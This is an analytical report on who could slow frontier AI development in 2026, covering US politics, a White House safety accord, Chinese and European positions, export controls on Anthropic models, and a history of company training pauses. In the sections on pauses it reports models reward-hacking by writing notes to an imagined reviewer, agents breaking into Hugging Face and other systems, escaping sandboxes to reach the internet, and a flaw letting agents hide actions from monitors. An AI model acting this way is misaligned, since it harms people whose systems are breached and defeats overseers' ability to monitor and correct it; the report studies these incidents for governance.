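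David Sacks made the fullest case for leaving any slowdown to the companies, in a 13 September post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, that by their own account their lead is growing, and that they can slow down without anyone's permission if what they see in their laboratories frightens them. He thought they also had selfish reasons to slow down, because they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers dislike unpredictable models. If they insisted on a new approval system first, he would conclude that they wanted regulatory capture.

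Sacks is right that the two leading companies could do a great deal without a law. But each would be taking a risk by slowing down unless it knew the other would too, and Sacks contradicts himself about whether they should coordinate. He accuses them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they can form a cartel, then says the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". An agreement between two dominant firms to hold back a product is exactly what antitrust lawyers worry about. The administration could have helped by saying what kind of safety agreement its antitrust enforcers would allow.

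Sacks's second difficulty is China. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* quotes his warning to CBS that "if we just pause all development, they will race ahead". But if Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, a long slowdown by those two would also give China time to catch up. His advice is consistent with his warning only if the slowdown is shorter than the two companies' lead over China.

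He also said that Amodei should explain how he would make AI safe or let someone else run Anthropic. If worried executives stepped down, people who worry less would run the AI companies.

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, but a government can have both. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe had already chosen liability, with strict rules that start on 9 December 2026. The European Union also has safety rules in its AI Act.

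### Congress

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave much the same reasons as the White House. According to The Week, he said that industries can "self-regulate" and that hurried rules would make the United States lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had said that there should be "rules and guardrails" but that slowing AI down was an "impossible endeavor".

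Other members, from both parties, disagreed with them. The Republican senator John Kennedy proposed a bill to make companies build a "kill switch" into their models. House Democrats demanded that the House cancel a planned recess to pass AI rules, and the independent senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. TimesLIVE reported that Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, dismissed much of the talk of doom but still wanted safety standards in law by the end of the year.

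None of this had produced a law by 2 December. CBS News had thought quick action unlikely, because Congress had passed little significant legislation in 2026. Voters elected a new Congress in November, but its members do not take their seats until January 2027.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, says that the US government has resisted the states' attempts to regulate AI and "punted responsibility to Congress". Congress rarely passes anything, so leaving a decision to it usually leaves things as they are.

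### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Sundar Pichai and Greg Brockman. The voluntary one-page agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

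The signatories agreed to four layers of checks:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- **An internal team.** The team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problem.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It assesses the same controls independently.
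- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and see that the company acts on them.

The accord's opening, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, gives the reasoning that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Zuckerberg had been arguing for something close to this, and Vance and Sacks had told the companies to do much the same. Amodei got the outside evaluators he had asked for. Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

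None of the four layers limits how fast capabilities may advance or specifies a result that should stop a training run. The accord also creates no common auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company's favourable audit may mean less than another's. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the checks into law might later make sense. Two weeks after Vance warned against cartels, the administration was encouraging the leading companies to coordinate on safety controls, though it had not encouraged them to coordinate on the pace of development.

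On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If the new term covers everything from chatbots to systems that surpass people, anyone who wants to ban only those systems will need another name for them.

### Beijing and Brussels

American officials usually cite China as the reason they cannot slow down. Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at an international meeting on AI governance in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, China's position in September was to promote cooperation while refusing to treat AI governance as a contest that China must be kept from winning. The state-backed *Global Times* attacked Amodei's essay, in part by saying that it aimed to exclude China from global AI governance.

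Chinese leaders also talk about danger, but they tend to attribute it to American systems. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, said Chinese developers may not be advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies report. He thought they should keep building more powerful models while weighing innovation against risk.

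Both sides of the American argument could use Xu's remark. If Chinese companies are too far behind to see the danger, the United States has time to slow down. But if they have to see it before they will hold back, they may keep going until they have caught up. Xu speaks for a company, not for Beijing, and we can't infer from a newspaper's hostility to an American executive's essay how the Chinese government would answer a formal offer with terms it had helped to write. Sacks may be right that China is "very unlikely" to join a global agreement, but American officials often treat that forecast as settled.

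Europe's leaders were more willing to slow AI development but have less power to do it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed calls for a pause and said she would invite the main AI companies to discuss the risks. A Commission spokesperson said companies must prove their services are safe for citizens to operate in the European Union. The Commission can therefore threaten to shut companies out of a large market, but it cannot order a company to stop training in California. A company could also withhold a model from European customers while using it to build the next one.

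### What Washington did to Anthropic

American officials twice used state power against a leading AI company in the first half of 2026, both times against Anthropic. The first dispute was about military use. Anthropic would not let the government use its Claude models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. On 27 February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a national security threat to the supply chain and barred it from government contracts, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

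Accounts differ on how far the ban reached. *Dispatches* says it covered any business that used Anthropic's products. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* describes a narrower rule, under which contractors such as Amazon and Google would have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. The essay defends the government's right to buy from someone else, arguing that an army cannot depend on a supplier that may cut it off over the meaning of a term like "mass surveillance". But it objects that officials went further and threatened to destroy a company for refusing their terms.

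According to *Can Prospects for Nuclear War Get Any Worse?*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, Altman then offered OpenAI's systems for the work that Anthropic had refused, and the dispute went to court. Amodei had controlled what his own company did, despite real harm to it, but if this account is right, a rival was ready to do the work instead. The government's power was also limited, since Anthropic stayed in business and listed its shares in November.

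Officials were steering AI here, but away from caution, by pushing a company to drop restrictions. Their power to do so may also shrink. The essay predicts that once AI is part of everything large contractors make, a contractor forced to choose between AI and its Pentagon contracts might keep the AI. This applies Hughes's idea of technological momentum to governments, since the longer a state waits, the harder the industry may be to influence.

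In the second episode, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit who may receive or use a technology, to stop foreign nationals from using two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and took effect at once, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not separate the affected users from the rest, so it switched both models off for everyone.

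Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* says officials were concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, that might let people use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

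The government took one of the world's most capable AI models off the market for 18 days without passing a law. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order meant partly to reduce burdensome AI regulation, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The June action may be an example of the "regulatory power" that he later claimed. It shows that officials can intervene, but it applied to the use of two finished models, so it doesn't prove that the government could stop a company from training new ones under the same law.

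### Who points to whom

In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026), a former deputy national security adviser to President Obama, describes the circular excuses of AI companies and the government. The companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government says that the market will set the pace, and both say that they could not stop anyway because of China. Rhodes calls this powerlessness an illusion.

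His description fits 2026 well but needs some corrections. Not all executives pointed to the government, since Zuckerberg said every company could pace itself. Rhodes wrote that Amodei warns people "without changing course", but Anthropic later delayed a training run, which is slight evidence against this. Vance and Sacks pointed to Anthropic and OpenAI more than to the market in general, and both companies were pointing to them. Chinese officials and executives spoke of risks from American models.

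Amodei and Altman have a reason to want a common rule, because slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage. Vance and Sacks have a reason to distrust a rule that the market leaders ask for. These are reasons to disagree about who should act, but they don't show that nobody can. Two companies could slow the frontier by agreement if Sacks is right, and the government could do it by law if Amodei is right. Both may be right, in which case either the companies or the government could slow AI down, and each is waiting for the other to act.

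The people involved lose very little by waiting like this, because each side can do what Bandura calls displacing responsibility onto the other. If a disaster happens, executives can say that they asked for rules, and officials can say that they told the companies to stop. The best evidence of sincerity would be an offer that the other side could accept, such as a company publishing the exact conditions under which it would slow down, or an administration approving a safety agreement between competitors. The September accord came closest, but the parties left out the question of speed, which had started the argument.

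### Unable, unwilling or uninformed

Governments may fail to slow AI because they can't, because they don't want to, or because they don't know enough to see why they should. The first reason explains most in Europe, where officials who favour a pause have no authority over the companies that would have to carry it out. It also partly explains why Congress fails to act, since individual members want rules but can't get a majority for them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* describes Washington as apparently years away from consensus and finds no concrete international agreements.

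Unwillingness explains the American executive's restraint better than inability does. Trump said that he had the power and that using it would hurt the economy and help China. Three months earlier, his administration had restricted two models with immediate effect because it saw a threat to national security.

Lack of knowledge is harder to separate from unwillingness, because Trump refuses partly out of a belief that the danger is a hoax. Sacks admitted to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab." The companies know the most about their own systems, but they also have money at stake in how governments regulate them, so officials have some reason to discount what the companies tell them.

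Officials could learn more, and have taken a step towards doing so. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a voluntary testing framework that the White House reviewed with four AI companies in August 2026. Developers may give the government an advanced model up to 30 days before its public release. That is too late to inform a decision about training, and a model that a company uses only for its own research has no release date from which to count the 30 days. Under the September accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board, not to the government.

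The administration therefore still depends on the companies for most of what it knows about frontier AI, partly by choice, since it made both arrangements voluntary. In June, officials acted despite their uncertainty. By Anthropic's account, they disabled its best models over a narrow problem for which they had given no detailed written evidence. But in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and the heads of three AI companies had publicly asked for a slower pace, the administration told the companies to handle it themselves.

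## What happened when companies tried to slow down, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, an appeal to every AI laboratory to slow down failed, and a board that dismissed its chief executive took him back within days. By September 2026, when the White House told AI companies to handle the danger themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their own training. Each episode is a rough test of control over development, because someone tried, or seemed to try, to slow the work, which then either slowed or continued.

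### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

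No leading company agreed to the pause, and no government imposed one. Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the date on the letter. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4 that it released in December. Some people who feared AI also refused to sign, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who thought six months was far too short.

In April, Altman said that the letter lacked technical nuance, but also that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. So OpenAI may have met the letter's main condition for a while without pausing anything, because it had finished one large model and not begun the next. An observer would have needed to know the company's plans to tell a pause from an ordinary gap between models.

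The letter is a weak test of control because most of the signatories had no authority over the companies. The public appeal was not enough to make the companies stop, but since none of them tried to, its failure is not evidence that they were unable to.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur.

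Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat.

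There is little evidence that this was a failed attempt to slow AI down, though people often describe it that way. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for two of the five days, wrote that the board did not dismiss Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Shortly before the dismissal, Altman had criticised her for co-writing a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its first Claude model until after ChatGPT came out. So the quarrel was partly about the pace of releases, even if that was not why the board dismissed him.

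The directors could not have stopped the research by removing Altman, whatever they wanted. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued similar work for a company that already supplied OpenAI's computers. The board might have done better if it had prepared its staff and investors and explained its reasons. The episode also suggests that Altman had more control over OpenAI than the board did. Since nearly all his employees would follow him to another company, he might also have been able to persuade them to slow down.

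### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new policy's explanation that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong safeguards could lead to "a world that is less safe".

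This is the replaceability argument, now written into company policy. It is stronger against a long pause than a short one, because a company several months ahead could stop for two weeks and keep its lead. A strict promise to stop once a model reaches a certain level of danger has another weakness, because it gives the company a reason to find that its model falls just short of that level.

In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept". But the company later stopped parts of its work several times without waiting for its rivals. The February revision had removed a duty to pause, but Anthropic could still choose to. The revision also made the company's behaviour harder to predict, since any pause now depended on what its leaders thought at the time.

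OpenAI kept a similar rule and applied it that summer. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow work on a dangerous model until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI wrote the framework, so the rule binds the company only until the company decides to change it.

### Mythos held back, Fable switched off

Anthropic's longest delay in 2026 was for Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that the company announced in early April that it would not release Mythos to the public. In an October post, Amodei said that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group still gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

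Anthropic was also having trouble with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February a version of Mythos began writing notes to a "reviewer" that no one had mentioned, apparently to get a higher score. The company discarded three days of training and went back to an earlier copy of the model. By spring, its staff were producing training environments, the simulated settings for these tasks, faster than they could check them. In April they froze all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features.

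These decisions were small, but executives and senior staff were steering in the ordinary sense when they saw a model learning something they did not want and changed how they trained it.

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a safer version of Mythos, but switched it off less than two weeks later because of a United States government order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* cites media reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order. He most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets his department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often used this power over sales of chip technology to China, but never so broadly.

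Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Officials lifted the controls after the company agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Because the government ordered the suspension, it should not count as an example of a company restraining itself.

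### The pauses of July and August

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then let the work resume one task at a time. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. By the time it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

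OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it started ten days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, while limiting its strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. Astra reached its first customers 27 days after OpenAI said it would slow down.

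Anthropic's models had also entered real computer systems without permission during tests. On 31 August the company said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, along with outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Most of the training had resumed by then, though some environments were still awaiting human review. Anthropic told Axios that it had needed the time to install live monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

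*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited an open letter from AI company employees for these pauses. More than 1,100 had signed it, including Amodei. The letter may have encouraged the longer pauses, but it cannot explain OpenAI's first restrictions, which followed directly from the attack. As thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted governments to prepare the tools for slowing down later, and had not yet asked anyone to slow down.

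### September's pause and the shelved model

Around 20 September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before restarting on 1 October.

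OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it halted the release after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

A company gives up more by shelving a trained model than by pausing a training run, because it has already paid for the training and cannot sell the result. But OpenAI had not abandoned the Astra line. A month later, thezvi already expected a version 6.2.

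### The delay to Anthropic's next model

Anthropic then postponed pretraining. In its prospectus of 26 October, it attributed a delay of more than a month to the need to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company was moving pretraining from November to January 2027. These are probably the same delay, as Tech Trenches assumes, though the prospectus gave no dates.

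Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. The summer's pauses, by contrast, followed break-ins or alarming test results. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

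Amodei argued in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the six-week delay is "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a six- to twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. He said he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

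Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, between the two announcements, and raised $81 billion. The listing gives the company reasons both to hurry and to be careful. Investors expect growth, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. But a public company also has more to lose from a disaster or a false statement about its own conduct.

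A reputation for caution may help to sell shares too. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to product launches and fundraising, but says it cannot prove that anyone planned this. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the delay made headlines, though purchases by index funds make that rise hard to interpret. Investors would struggle to force the company to speed up, because the founders hold a majority of the votes. Anthropic also did not urgently need the money, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

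### The stoppages of 2026 side by side

| Date | Who decided | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Stated cost | Did rivals match it? | Could outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Hacking ability | About four months | Much of a lead of several months | No matching delay known | The absence of a release, but not when the model was ready |
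| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments; most new product features | Flawed environments; weak security | About a month for the environments | None given | No matching freeze known | No |
| 12 to 30 June | US Commerce Department | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Reported way round safeguards | 18 days | Disruption to customers | Not voluntary; officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Yes, though the order was secret |
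| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models for release; its largest planned run | Hugging Face attack; Astra's abilities | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | "Great cost and delays" | Partly, by Anthropic | No |
| 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI | Astra work below the new security standard; its release | Possible "critical" hacking ability | 27 days to first release | Included in the row above | No matching delay known | The release date, but not the original plan |
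| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments; some hacking tests | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks, longer for some | None given | OpenAI had paused too | Not at the time |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Research model reached the internet | 11 days | Competitive disadvantage | No; Anthropic released Opus 5.5 | Only in part |
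| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended | None given | No; Google announced a new model | The absence of a release |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident; higher standard | At least six weeks | Six weeks against close rivals | Not by 2 December | The prospectus supports a delay, but not the dates |

### Whether the field slowed

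Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, on 30 September, the day before the pause ended, but restricted access at first. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had planned to start pretraining its next model.

These releases do not prove that rivals sped up to exploit a pause. A company cannot train a frontier model in two days, so Anthropic must have been preparing Opus 5.5 long before OpenAI stopped. OpenAI's rivals kept to plans they already had. The releases do not prove that the pauses were empty, either. A model on sale in the autumn had finished most of its training by the summer, so a pause in September would delay products that might otherwise have come out months later.

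Better evidence about the underlying pace at Anthropic comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. The estimate covers one kind of ability, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

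If that estimate is right, a short pause does little to reverse the acceleration. Suppose a company moves at twice its old speed but stops completely for six weeks of the year. In the remaining 46 weeks it makes as much progress as it used to make in 92, about 1.8 times the old yearly total. Anthropic did not stop completely during any of its pauses, so they probably slowed it by less than this example suggests.

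OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to slowing the field together in the summer, when both paused some reinforcement learning within weeks of each other. Each had its own reason to stop, having just discovered that its models were breaking into other people's systems, so the pauses don't show that one company was following the other's example, as players do in an assurance game. In early September, Nolan counted Anthropic as only the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause, although Meta had reported a similar break-in by one of its models in August.

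So executives can stop particular training runs for days or weeks, and can hold back a finished model for longer. Nothing in 2026 shows that one company's pause slowed the field. The leading companies might be able to slow it together, but this is untested because they have never all paused at once, or for longer than the gap between them. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It says it has practised pacing within the company, but that pacing across the industry requires governments and companies to coordinate.

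### What outsiders could check

OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Anthropic disclosed the August pauses after it had resumed most of its training. OpenAI restarted on 1 October but did not report this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival willing to hold back in return cannot match a pause it learns about only after it ends. If it doesn't know that the other company has restarted, it may hold back alone.

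Verifying a pause means establishing that the work stopped and that it would otherwise have gone ahead. Anyone with access can check fairly easily whether the work stopped, because a large training run leaves computer logs and uses a lot of power. Showing that it would have gone ahead requires a schedule recorded before the company decided to change it. Tech Trenches' main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining. A company could answer this complaint by giving its schedule to an independent evaluator in advance.

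Outsiders had some access by the autumn. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI therefore resumed training on its own judgment that it was safe. Both companies have promised to give resident evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi says the evaluators have received less, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

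Anthropic's 14-day rule is even harder to check, because it exempts work on alignment and security. The same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides how to classify it. Tech Trenches found no commitment to log or publish how the company uses a new model during those two weeks.

None of this means the companies invented their pauses. Thousands of people work at the two companies, and some have criticised their employers in public, so it would be hard to hide that a pause was invented.

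### How much the pauses cost

OpenAI said its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Altman and Brockman said the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and Amodei said much the same about holding back Mythos. Neither company has given a figure for the sales or customers it lost.

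The competitive record is consistent with these claims but does not confirm them. Astra impressed users in September, yet by late October thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. OpenAI's 11-day pause may have contributed, but a frontier model takes months to develop. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which thezvi called slow by the company's standards. He listed several likely reasons, including customers' dislike of some of its models and problems over Fable's data rules. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and has said that this hurts it with customers. That safety measure may have lost it more sales than any of its training pauses.

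The cost of delaying pretraining is also uncertain. Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud computing even if the computing goes unused, so leaving the machines idle for six weeks would waste a great deal of money. But it can use them to serve customers or run other research instead.

Sceptics can accept that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped what they said they stopped, and still point out that most of the pauses were short and followed incidents that gave the companies little choice. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has legal and practical reasons to switch them off, whatever it thinks about the pace of AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the August pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

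The sceptics' explanation fits Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and the November delay less well. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for months because of what others might do with it, and says it postponed pretraining without an incident forcing it to. If a rival has moved ahead by January and Anthropic still extends the delay, it will have shown that it is willing to fall behind, which an 11-day pause after an accident cannot show.

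## What the evidence implies for governance

The reasons companies race determine how far a government should rely on a company's willingness to fall behind. If a few executives choose the pace, it matters who they are and who can overrule them. If competition sets the pace, their successors would behave much the same, and the remedy is a verifiable limit for all companies.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

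The pauses of 2026 suggest that executives have real discretion inside their own companies, which is a reason to give other people power over how they use it. A board's veto should cover training and internal use as well as release. Anthropic's current scaling policy gives its chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, among others, a chance to veto large advances in capability. But thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can rewrite the policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust it. A law could make such vetoes permanent, and liability would give directors a financial reason to use them.

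Employees often learn of a danger before directors do. Jacob Coxon gave up his shares when he left Anthropic and spoke out. Whistle-blower protection could let someone in his position report a concealed training run to a regulator without losing money or a job. Conflict-of-interest rules could stop directors from voting on a release that would raise the value of their own shares. These measures would help almost regardless of what drives the race, but they can't stop a careless company from overtaking a careful one.

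If competition is the main cause, companies need shared limits. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among AI developers that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. These limits need penalties in a prisoner's dilemma but perhaps not in an assurance game. A government that can't tell which game the companies are in can safely include penalties, because companies that want to comply will never incur them.

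If companies race because they misjudge one another, better information could slow them, as it might have slowed the American missile programme. Resident evaluators, published measures of progress and the incident hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed in September could all help. But as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggested, information can also make the leading company less careful, unless companies have agreed how to respond to it.

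### The Collingridge dilemma

When money and infrastructure drive a technology's development, the timing of a rule matters as much as its content. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, regulators can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Hughes's concept of technological momentum explains why change gets harder.

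Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described the same problem for AI. Premature rules might be badly designed and obstruct progress, but waiting could mean tolerating serious danger, and research into the risks might take decades to mature. He suggested that companies adopt rough "if-then commitments" early and revise them as they learn. In such a commitment, a company promises to add a certain safeguard or stop if a model shows a certain dangerous ability.

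This approach lets companies weaken their promises as well as improve them. Anthropic weakened its own in February 2026, when it dropped its duty to pause. A legislature could keep the rules flexible by letting an agency, rather than the companies, revise them.

Recursive self-improvement would make the dilemma worse by leaving less time between discovering a harm and losing the chance to prevent it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

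Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, this could mean building the means to slow down before deciding whether to use them. Chips and data centres are a good place to begin, because few companies make the most advanced chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. But each new contract gives suppliers and shareholders another reason to oppose limits on computing power.

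In September, Amodei suggested two ways to pace AI: limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, or blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh adds that a cap on computing would directly reduce demand for chips and thresholds would not, so chipmakers have less reason to fight thresholds. However, thresholds are harder to check from outside, because someone has to test a model to learn what it can do, while an inspector can count chips.

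### Amodei's five principles

The main proposals of late 2026 differ in what they treat as the cause of the race and in who would enforce the remedy.

| Proposal | Assumed cause | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Competition, and AI that speeds up its own development | A government agency |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Competition, and not knowing what rivals are doing | None named |
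| Sanders and Casar's ban | Executives who race for profit and won't stop themselves | A new federal department, with criminal penalties |
| Zuckerberg's and Huang's reliance on incentives and existing law | No general failure, since each company can control its own pace | Customers and courts |

Amodei calls his list an early outline for legislation. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) and Parekh describe the principles in more detail:

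- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess frontier models when they start training them or using them internally, as well as before releasing them, and disclose serious incidents.
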